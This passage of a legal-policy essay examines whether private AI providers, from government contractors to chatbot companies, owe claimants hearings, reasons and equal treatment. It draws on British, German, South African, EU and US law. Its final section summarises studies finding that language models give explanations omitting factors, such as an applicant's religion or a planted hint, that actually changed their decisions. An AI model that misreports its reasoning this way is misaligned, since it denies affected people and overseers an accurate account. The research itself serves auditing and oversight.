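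Independent providers might owe a weaker duty. In an earlier South African case, a private trust wanted to evict a public school from its land. The Constitutional Court held that the trust did not have to provide education but must not impair the pupils' right to it. By the same reasoning, a company that wanted to close an AI-run school mid-year might have to wait until the pupils had places elsewhere.

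### A care home in Birmingham

Britain's Human Rights Act forbids public authorities from breaching the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, such as the rights to a fair hearing and to respect for one's home. Section 6(3)(b) extends this duty to "any person certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature", and section 6(5) exempts the private acts of such bodies. The Act therefore governs how a private prison treats its inmates, but probably not how it orders supplies.

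YL was an 84-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Birmingham City Council had a legal duty to arrange care for her and placed her in a home belonging to Southern Cross, a company with about 29,000 beds. The council and the health service paid most of the fees, and her daughter added £35 a week. In June 2006, after disputed complaints about the family's behaviour, the company gave YL 28 days' notice to leave. A psychiatrist reported that a move would certainly make her condition worse. YL argued that the notice violated her right to respect for her home.

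In *YL v Birmingham City Council and others* (2007), the House of Lords held by three to two that a private care home company was not performing a public function. Lord Scott, in the majority, described the company as a business that sold a service, competed with others, chose its residents and had no special legal powers over them. He said the council's fees were payment for that service, not a subsidy. If contracting out a council's work made the contractor a public authority, he asked, "where does this end?", since a company that supplied lifeguards to a municipal swimming pool might then be one too.

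Lord Bingham and Baroness Hale dissented. Parliament knew in 1998 that private firms were doing work that councils used to do, and the two judges thought it had written section 6(3)(b) for exactly this situation. The state had accepted responsibility for people like YL, at public expense if necessary. Baroness Hale also answered the lifeguard problem fairly well, by distinguishing supplying a care home with laundry services from "providing a service to individual members of the public at public expense". Her distinction would still leave hard cases, possibly including the lifeguard.

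Lord Scott's best point was that YL didn't need the Act, because she could sue for breach of contract. The council's contract obliged Southern Cross to respect Convention rights, and YL's own agreement with the company included that promise. Most people harmed by a government contractor have no such agreement. An American agency could do the same by requiring its software vendor to promise claimants directly that it will keep records and give reasons, but that would protect people only where the agency required it. YL kept her place because the company withdrew the notice before the ruling.

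### Parliament's corrections

Parliament reversed the result within about a year. A 2008 statute provided that, for the purposes of the *Human Rights Act 1998*, a care home performs a public function when it looks after someone under arrangements like YL's. The *Care Act 2014* extended this to personal care in people's own homes, if a public authority arranges or funds it under specified powers.

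These provisions named particular services, so courts applied the old test to everything else. In 2024 the High Court heard the case of Mr Sammut, who had received publicly funded mental-health aftercare in a private nursing home. The court called the home's functions "entirely private" and struck out the human-rights part of the claim, according to *Significant changes for independent health and care providers of mental health services* by the law firm Bevan Brittan. The 2014 correction did not apply because public bodies had arranged his care under the Mental Health Act rather than the Care Act.

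The *Mental Health Act 2025* closed that gap on 6 April 2026, when it began to cover private providers of this aftercare and of in-patient psychiatric assessment and treatment that the health service arranges or pays for. JUSTICE (2025), a legal charity that campaigned for the change, says people had "slipped through the cracks" of earlier attempts. None of the three statutes covers a company that assesses benefit claims or teaches children.

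### A football fan and Facebook

In 2006 a 16-year-old Bayern Munich supporter went to an away match in Duisburg. Fans fought afterwards, and the police detained about 50 people, including him. The Duisburg club banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008. It could do this because the clubs had authorised one another to issue nationwide bans. Prosecutors dropped the case against him because any guilt was minor, but Duisburg kept the ban in place without hearing him. Bayern expelled him and cancelled his season ticket.

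He lost in three courts and then complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Its *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) starts from the general rule that private parties may choose whom they deal with and that the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment does not usually bind them. But judges must take constitutional rights into account when they interpret private law, which is known as indirect horizontal effect. The guarantee applied here because the clubs had opened their matches to a large public without picking individuals, and a ban considerably affected a person's part in social life. The judges suggested that a monopoly or "a position of structural advantage" might also make the guarantee apply in other cases.

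An organiser in this position needs a factual reason to exclude someone. It must make a reasonable effort to establish the facts, normally hear the person first, and give reasons on request. A well-founded concern about future trouble is enough, even without proof of a crime. While an investigation is open, the organiser may largely rely on the police and prosecutors, provided it checks that the allegations are plausible.

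The fan still lost because the courts had found that he knowingly associated with a violent group, and he had been able to answer the allegations during the litigation. The ruling came almost ten years after his ban expired, so it was more useful to later fans than to him. By then the German football association had changed its guidelines to require a hearing, normally before a ban.

In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, extended this reasoning to Facebook, which had deleted posts and suspended accounts under its ban on hate speech. The court accepted that Facebook may set stricter rules than the law does, according to The Independent's *Top German court rules Facebook illegally removed ‘hate speech’ posts*. But German courts can strike out unfair terms in standard contracts, and *Federal Supreme Court finds Facebook terms of use ineffective* (Etteldorf,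 2021) reports that Facebook's terms lacked required protections for users. Facebook had to commit itself to telling users about a deletion, at least afterwards, and to warning them before suspending an account. In both cases it had to give its reason, let the user respond and then decide again.

The Munich court of appeal (OLG München) applied the rule in December 2021 in *Keine Account-Sperre ohne Anhörung* ("No account suspension without a hearing"). It held that where the terms lack these commitments, a user can in principle stop the company from deleting the post or suspending the account again. EU legislation has since imposed similar duties on online platforms.

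### Two American companies under the three systems

Take FAST, the government contractor that built MiDAS, and OpenAI, an independent provider, if it closed a woman's account halfway through her benefits appeal. The three countries would probably treat them like this:

| System | What triggers the duty | FAST | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | A public function under legislation | Probably bound while the software made findings alone | Probably not bound |
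| Britain | A function of a public nature, or a service that Parliament has named | Probably not bound | Not bound |
| Germany | Power over participation in social life | Little added, since the agency is already bound | Possibly bound to give notice, reasons and a chance to reply |

South Africa's test fits FAST best, though not perfectly. Cash Paymaster dealt with recipients itself and controlled their access to the money, whereas FAST supplied software and the agency chose to let it decide on its own. A South African court could call that software the agency's "operational arm", as it did Cash Paymaster, but the argument would weaken once staff reviewed each finding.

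In Britain, Lord Scott would see FAST as an ordinary commercial supplier. It is unclear whether even Baroness Hale's approach would cover FAST, because it served the agency and not the claimants. A claimant could argue that accusing someone of fraud and seizing her tax refund is an exercise of the state's coercive power, which both sides in *YL* agreed was a public function. But the agency legally held that power, so she would probably have to sue the agency instead of FAST.

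The British approach would bind publicly funded providers more readily. If Parliament's rule for care applied to schooling, Unbound Academy would have public-law duties because Arizona pays for its pupils, regardless of whether education is traditionally a public function.

Of the three, only German law offers much against OpenAI. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone, as the stadiums were. But the banned fan could not watch professional football at any other ground, while OpenAI has competitors. The Facebook rulings help her more, because they depended on whether the company's terms were fair. She could argue that terms allowing OpenAI to close her account without giving a reason or letting her respond are unfair too. A German court might answer that losing a private assistant matters less than losing a place in public debate. The German duties would not help the woman whom a chatbot misinformed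 about her deadline, because they cover exclusion but not accuracy.

### Private freedom and the discretion of judges

Critics object that horizontal effect erodes private freedom. A liberal constitution normally makes the state justify what it does to citizens but lets citizens act without justifying themselves. Once a private organiser has to investigate, hear people and give reasons, it starts to resemble a public authority. Brandwein (2022), in *Die Grundrechtsbindung privater Akteure*, discusses the view that the stadium ruling moved Germany towards applying constitutional rights directly to companies. German scholars disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Matthias Ruffert called it correct on its own facts, but Verfassungsblog's *Warum der Stadionverbots-Beschluss weit mehr ist als nur Common Sense* (2018) considers it more than common sense, given that the court spent more than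 eight years on it.

The loss of freedom in these cases was fairly small. The Duisburg club did not have to admit the fan, and Facebook could keep its own rules on hate speech. Both mainly lost the freedom to exclude people without explanation. If Southern Cross had lost, it could still have tried to justify moving YL, and Baroness Hale noted that it would have kept its own Convention rights. This partly answers the American worry that a company bound by the constitution would lose its own freedom of speech.

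The objection about judicial discretion is stronger. The German constitutional court listed factors that may matter, including a service's importance to society and one side's social power, but left civil courts wide latitude in applying them. The developer of an AI tutor could not tell from that list whether it had to hold hearings. German courts also disagreed about social media before 2021. A survey by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestags (2022), includes a 2019 Berlin decision that a platform may not remove lawful opinions and a 2020 Dresden decision upholding a platform's guidelines.

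Britain's brief statutory phrase worked little better, since five senior judges agreed on the facts of *YL* but still split three to two. In South Africa, the judges even set the terms on which a company had to work, though they had two weeks to prevent millions of people from losing their income. A statute that names the services it covers is much easier for a company to follow, but someone whose care falls outside the list, as Sammut's did, has to wait for the next amendment.

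## What do AI, data-protection and discrimination statutes already require?

Several statutes already require private companies to explain automated decisions, offer human review of them or avoid discrimination, and courts can apply these statutes without asking whether the company performs a public function. Most apply to decisions about individuals, no matter who makes them. They therefore cover lenders and employers fairly well, government contractors only partly, and chatbots that give advice hardly at all.

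### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 keeps its heaviest duties for uses that it lists as high-risk. The list includes software that:

- decides for a public authority who qualifies for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim them;
- scores people's creditworthiness, or assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance;
- decides school admissions or assesses what pupils have learned, including to choose what they study next;
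- helps a judge research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, or does similar work in arbitration.

MiDAS, the teaching software at Unbound Academy and the AAA's AI Arbitrator would probably all count as high-risk in Europe. ChatGPT usually would not when it answers a question about benefits, because OpenAI is not acting for the agency. OpenAI only has to make clear that the user is talking to a machine.

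The developer of a high-risk system must check its training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The organisation that uses the system must put competent people in charge of it and tell those affected that it is in use.

Article 27 comes closer than most legislation to the idea of a quasi-public service. It requires public bodies, and "private entities providing public services", to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Lenders and insurers must do the same for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The assessment must identify which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The Act's preamble lists education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public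 services. A company that runs a state-funded school would almost certainly be covered, but it is unclear from the Act whether a fee-paying school would be. The school would have to send the results to a regulator, but parents would have no right to see them.

When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person the right to ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". If a benefits office stopped a woman's payments because of a vendor's software, she could demand an explanation from the office but not from the vendor.

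Anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act. Fines for breaking the main duties on developers and users can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act leaves penalties for breaching Articles 27 and 86 to each member state. The Act creates no new right to damages.

Most of this was not yet in force in December 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments published in July, delayed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which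 systems are high-risk were also postponed. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists December 2027 as the start date for the obligations on these systems.

### What Europeans can already demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. Article 22 generally prohibits software from making decisions alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights cover much of the *Goldberg* list, but Article 22 does not require a benefit to continue while the person contests the decision. Breaches can lead to compensation and to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

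In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company that produces a credit score is itself making an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, it told her in outline but kept the weightings secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court rejected that argument because only the bank would then owe her an explanation, and it lacked the information to give one. Crawford and Schultz make much the same complaint about American agencies and their vendors.

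The SCHUFA ruling is less useful against many government contractors. SCHUFA collected data and calculated scores for its own business, which made it a "controller", the party that owes the GDPR's duties to individuals. A vendor that processes an agency's data on the agency's instructions is normally a "processor", which has much narrower duties. FAST would probably have been a processor. A firm that sold fraud scores to many agencies from its own database would look more like SCHUFA.

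In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring firm, had rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the firm had used and how it had used them to reach that rating. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is easy to understand. It might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a benefits claimant might learn that she would have qualified if the software had recorded three children instead of two. If a company claims that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Idaho, by contrast,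 refused to disclose its home-care formula until families sued.

Article 22 can also cover the loss of an account. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber's deactivation of drivers suspected of fraud, finding that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic. If software closed a European user's ChatGPT account during her benefits appeal, she could rely on this ruling, but she would have to show that losing the account affected her about as seriously as losing work.

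### Why American lenders must give reasons

Since the 1970s, American law has required private lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving it, and either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the company that supplied the report, so that she can check it and dispute mistakes. Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

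The explanation need not be detailed. The official commentary on the rules suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. That is less than the Court of Justice required of Dun & Bradstreet, but it would have improved on Florida's Medicaid notices, which left out the income that the state had counted. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, and lenders owe it without being state actors.

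### Rules for federal agencies and their vendors

The White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The first covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. Federal agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their impact, train staff to oversee them and, where appropriate, offer affected people human review and an appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The second memorandum covers contracts from autumn 2025. It tells agencies to secure the contract terms they need to meet the first memorandum's requirements, and to avoid depending on a single vendor.

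The Social Security Administration would have to follow these rules if it used AI to stop someone's SSI payments. But the memoranda give claimants no right to sue, and they don't bind state agencies, so they would not have applied to MiDAS, TennCare Connect or Florida's Medicaid system. A president can also withdraw them at any time.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad American statute on AI decisions in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The original required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law, signed on 14 May 2026, drops that duty and no longer requires impact assessments or risk-management programmes. The legislature passed it less than two weeks after its introduction, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated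 Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The text of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. From 1 January 2027, the organisation using the software must:

1. Tell people that it uses such software. A prominent public notice is enough.
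2. If the decision goes against someone, send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days.
3. On request, tell her how to correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than just accept the software's output. Michigan's examiners, who applied the same rules as MiDAS, would have failed that test. Developers must document a system's limits and intended uses for the organisation using it, but they do not have to give the documents to the person affected.

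Several exceptions in Colorado's law apply to the services with the worst records. The law does not cover activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, which might exclude a system like MiDAS. It mostly exempts organisations that must comply with the federal health-privacy law, and the contractors that serve them. Those organisations include Medicare Advantage insurers and, generally, state Medicaid programmes. The only users the law binds are those that count as a "person doing business in Colorado". It is unclear whether a state agency does, although the provisions on schools mention district appeals, which suggests that public bodies are covered. The law also exempts "classroom personalization", which would cover much of what Alpha's software does, whereas the EU lists software that uses test results to steer a pupil's learning as high-risk.

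General chatbots are exempt if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their terms prohibit such use. Even without this exemption, the law would not help the woman whom a chatbot misinformed about her appeal deadline, because advice is not a decision.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030 his office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, which suggests it expected very few cases.

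California has its own rules for automated decisions, which start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Organisations of any size, including non-profits | Businesses above about $28 million in revenue, or with large holdings or sales of personal data |
| Trigger | Software materially influences the decision | Software decides without real human involvement |
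| Public benefits | Covered | Not covered |
| Notice beforehand | That the organisation uses the software | Also how it works and how to opt out |
| Explanation afterwards | The software's role in the decision | How it processed the person's data, and its output |
| Human involvement | Review, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

California's rules give people a fuller explanation but cover fewer decisions. A company could probably avoid them by having a trained employee with real authority consider each case, which would be a good result if the employee actually considered it.

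### Attempts to stop the state laws

xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date of Colorado's new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and LawFuel reports that the agreed pause in enforcement covers the new law as well as the old one. The Colorado Attorney General's Office was taking comments on its detailed rules until at least 26 October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw fairly objected that this promise is not binding, but it also means that claimants can expect little help in 2027.

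Congress could override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A House draft from June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Its sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

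None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. A ban only on state regulation of AI development might remove Colorado's duties on developers but leave its duties on the organisations that use their software. Those organisations would then have to explain systems that the developers no longer had to document.

### Discrimination and federal money

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal funds. Similar statutes cover disability, age and, in education, sex. These statutes bind the funded provider directly, so Unbound Academy must comply if it takes federal education money. Texas vouchers would not bring an Alpha campus under them, because the vouchers are state money. Government contractors are usually not covered either, because an agency that buys software is paying for a product,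 not giving financial assistance. The agency remains responsible if it discriminates through the contractor.

Federal discrimination statutes have become much weaker against unintended disparities. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against unequal outcomes under their own regulations. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such enforcement the lowest priority, and in December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. If a benefits model wrongly rejected Black claimants twice as often as white ones, without anyone intending it, the claimants could not sue under Title VI and the federal government would probably not act for them.

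The administration argues that liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations to make decisions by race to balance their numbers. That can happen, but AI is a difficult case for a rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination, because a model can learn to use a postcode as a stand-in for race without anyone intending it.

Disparate-impact protections have weakened less in employment law. Congress wrote them into the main employment statute in 1991, so an executive order cannot remove them, and workers can still sue even though the federal employment agency has stopped pursuing such complaints.

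Some of these duties apply even to independent providers that receive no public money. An 1866 statute bars intentional racial discrimination in private contracts, including those for subscriptions and private schooling. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires many businesses open to the public to serve disabled people, but courts disagree about whether it covers services that exist only online.

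### Suing the vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In January 2024 the court held that he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that it was the employers' agent, and in July the court let that claim proceed. The law firm Proskauer explains that he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. Federal employment statutes define an employer to include its agents, so Workday could be liable without hiring anyone.

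The court distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the software company has taken no part in the decision. Workday allegedly did take part, because its own AI scored and ranked applicants. When the court let older applicants bring their age claims together in 2025, it excluded anyone whom the software had screened only on criteria the employer chose.

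A vendor that merely applies the state's formula is easier to sue under *Blum* but harder to sue under this distinction. FAST could have argued that MiDAS was like the spreadsheet because Michigan had written the rules. A tool that makes its own predictions, like nH Predict, is easier to treat as an agent.

The applicants have struggled to get evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the employers own the data and Workday's contracts restrict its access. Workday could also keep some of its bias testing confidential, since its lawyers had used the results to give legal advice.

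In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the applicants suing Workday argue that gaps in a work history act as a proxy for disability. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its Californian headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday as saying that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. On 9 March 2027 it will consider whether the case can go ahead as a full class action.

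A benefits claimant could not simply copy Mobley's claim, because Title VI does not define a recipient of federal funds to include its agents. State law may offer more protection. Colorado's new statute confirms that a developer can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws when a customer uses its system as intended. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the customer, and the developer cannot use its contract to make the customer pay for the developer's own discrimination.

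### Britain's equality duty

British law addresses biased software partly through the duties of the public authorities that buy it. The Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity in everything they do, including choosing a supplier.

Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over its use of cameras that scanned crowds in Cardiff and compared faces with a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld its training data as commercially confidential. The judges found that understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, because a public authority cannot delegate this duty. Bridges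 did not have to show bias, and the court had no clear evidence of it.

An agency that takes the ruling seriously would refuse to buy software it cannot test. But the duty concerns process, so an authority that investigates properly and finds a disparity may still go ahead. People enforce the duty through judicial review, which usually leads to a declaration or an order to decide again, not compensation. The duty also binds private bodies when they exercise public functions, but the Human Rights Act defines those functions, so the narrow reading in *YL* limits the duty here too.

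Another part of the Equality Act goes further than American law. With some exceptions, businesses that serve the public must avoid unjustified disparate impact, which British law calls indirect discrimination, and make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Customers can sue for damages. A company whose benefits chatbot worked badly for blind users could therefore break British law even if it had no public funding or government contract.

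### The remaining gaps

Hearings are the scarcest of the three protections. Colorado's law, California's rules and the American credit statutes all let the decision take effect before anyone reconsiders it, and none of them would keep a claimant's payments running. The EU's Article 86 will fill some of the gaps in explanation from December 2027, but the duty will fall on the organisation that made the decision. In the United States, the position in December 2026 was roughly this:

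| Position | Due process | Non-discrimination | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contractor | Missing against the vendor; the agency owes it | Vendor liability mainly in employment and under state law | Missing against the vendor, even under Colorado's new law |
| Publicly funded provider | Only where a specific statute grants it, as Medicare's does | Intentional discrimination covered where the money is federal; unequal outcomes largely unenforced | Patchy; some rights for pupils and patients |
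| Independent provider | Missing | Intentional racial discrimination covered; disability uncertain online; unequal outcomes largely missing | Missing for advice and closed accounts; required for credit |

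## Can AI providers give reasons, hearings and equal treatment, and at what cost?

AI providers could fill some of these gaps cheaply. Software that applies written rules already works out the facts a claimant needs, although Florida's mainframe then deleted them. Accurate reasons are harder to get from language models, because the reasons they give often leave out something that changed their answer. Holding hearings costs more than giving reasons, and is worth the money mainly where someone can still stop the harm.

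### The legal reason and the computation behind it

Suppose a state ends a woman's food aid. The legal reason might be that it counted her monthly income as $2,300, above her household's limit of $2,000. The computation is how the software reached that figure, including which payroll records it matched to her, what it deducted, and how any machine-learning model weighted her data. She can contest the legal reason with a payslip, even if she never learns the computation.

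This distinction partly answers the objection that companies cannot explain AI because nobody fully understands it. An inspector can fine a restaurant for storing food too warm without explaining the physics of his thermometer, as long as he can show that it is accurate. But the restaurant can check the reading with its own thermometer, while a nursing-home patient cannot check a prediction of how long she will need care.

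Even an accurate prediction may not amount to a legal reason. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that an institution must separately justify the step from a forecast to a claim about a person. Their example is an employer who can forecast how long applicants will stay in a job and takes a low score as proof of poor diligence. Tools like nH Predict raise the same problem. If similar patients usually went home after 17 days, that is some evidence about a particular patient. But the insurer has to decide whether she still needs skilled care, and its explanation should address her condition.

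The safest design lets ordinary code decide and uses a language model only to write the letter explaining the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested this design with 20 models on 420 invented denials, some of them under the federal rules for food aid, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar it. One model's explanation correctly cited the assets but left out the home, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would have been refused again. If the family had instead appealed and proved that the agency overvalued its savings, it could still have lost because of the home.

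When several rules barred an applicant, the five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 92–99% of cases cited enough facts that changing them could reverse the decision. The smallest open models did so in 23–70% of cases. When there were four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every applicable rule helped most of the weaker models much more fully explain their decisions. Checking whether the stated reasons were true detected very few incomplete explanations, because the stated reasons were usually true.

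The cases were invented, so the rates do not show how often real letters would fail. But an agency can avoid most of the problem by having its code print every ground for refusal, with or without a language model to improve the wording.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what changed its answer?

When a language model makes the decision itself, researchers have no separate list of reasons to check its explanation against, so they change one fact at a time and see whether the decision changes.

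In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on screening job candidates, loan applicants and prospective students, using pairs of applications that differed in one detail, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. They counted a factor as hidden if it significantly shifted approvals but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it called the first applicant's debt-to-income ratio too high but said the second applicant's good credit outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

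Every hidden effect of race or gender in the main tests favoured women or minority applicants. Another model or type of job might produce the opposite. The models are several generations old, so the size of the effects may have changed. The more lasting problem is that the rejected applicant would have received a letter that cited his debts and looked lawful. A duty to explain decisions would not expose this kind of discrimination, because someone has to compare many decisions to find it.

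Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested eight newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. For each of 100 invented clients, each model chose one of 13 financial advisers and named the three client details, out of 18, that had most influenced its choice. The researchers then changed each detail in turn. In 57.6% of responses, a detail the model had not named mattered more than the least influential of the three it had named. The test is demanding, since a model could name the two most important details and still fail. When the models rated how risky a prompt was, the figure was 25.8%. More reasoning seems to help. On a related measure, which kept one detail and hid the others, GPT-5.4's omission rate in the adviser task fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

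Many models write out their working before they answer, and users often do not see it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion. The models followed the hint 10,506 times:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its hidden working | 55.4% |
| In both the working and the answer | 32.4% |
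| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

The share that mentioned the hint only in hidden reasoning ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which can miss paraphrases. The choice of method matters a lot in this field. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, one classification method rated 69.7% of the models' reasoning faithful and another rated 82.6%.

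Companies should therefore keep the hidden reasoning for appeals and audits, since it often contains what the answer omits, though it is still incomplete evidence. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models gave opposite answers to the same question, their reasoning was almost as similar as when they gave the same answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explained their decisions better, in that the changes they proposed to a text were more likely to alter their own decision about it.

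Officials also give reasons that differ from their real motives, and the law mostly tolerates it. But a model can be tested on the same file a thousand times with only the claimant's religion changed, and a caseworker can't. For benefits decisions, good regulation would require a model to output the facts it found and the rule it applied, and ordinary code to check that the rule gives that result on those facts. This would not work for judgements that have no exact rule, such as whether a child is ready for the next school year.

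### Secret formulas

A company that can explain its system may refuse to, because competitors would learn how it works. American courts have dealt with such refusals in two different ways.

The judge in the Houston teachers' case observed in 2017 that a score from SAS's secret formula for rating teachers could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a glitch in the code. The school district conceded that it would not promptly correct a faulty score, since a new calculation could change every other teacher's rating. Yet the judge did not think SAS had to publish its formula. If a public agency makes such decisions with a secret algorithm, he wrote, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

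The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more tolerant a year earlier. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge gave him six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. Its maker, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighted his answers and criminal record. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the information used in the score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It required future reports that include a score to include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

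A warning like this is a weak safeguard, because a judge who knows that scores may be unreliable still can't tell whether a particular score is. The Houston approach is better for claimants, but it makes vendors choose between keeping their secrets and selling to public agencies. A confidential inspection by a court's expert would often satisfy both sides, provided the expert faced fewer restrictions than the one in Houston.

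### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

*Loomis* depends on a human decision-maker who treats the software as one consideration among several. The evidence that people do this is mixed.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult questions about food-aid rules. A control group worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question, and the researchers varied how many suggestions were correct. Chatbots that were 96–100% accurate raised caseworkers' scores by 27 points. But on the questions the control group mostly got right, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy.

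They spent about half a minute on each question and could not look anything up, so a reviewer with time and a full file should do better. The effort needed to correct a mistake also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Overruling MiDAS would also have taken Michigan's examiners extra work.

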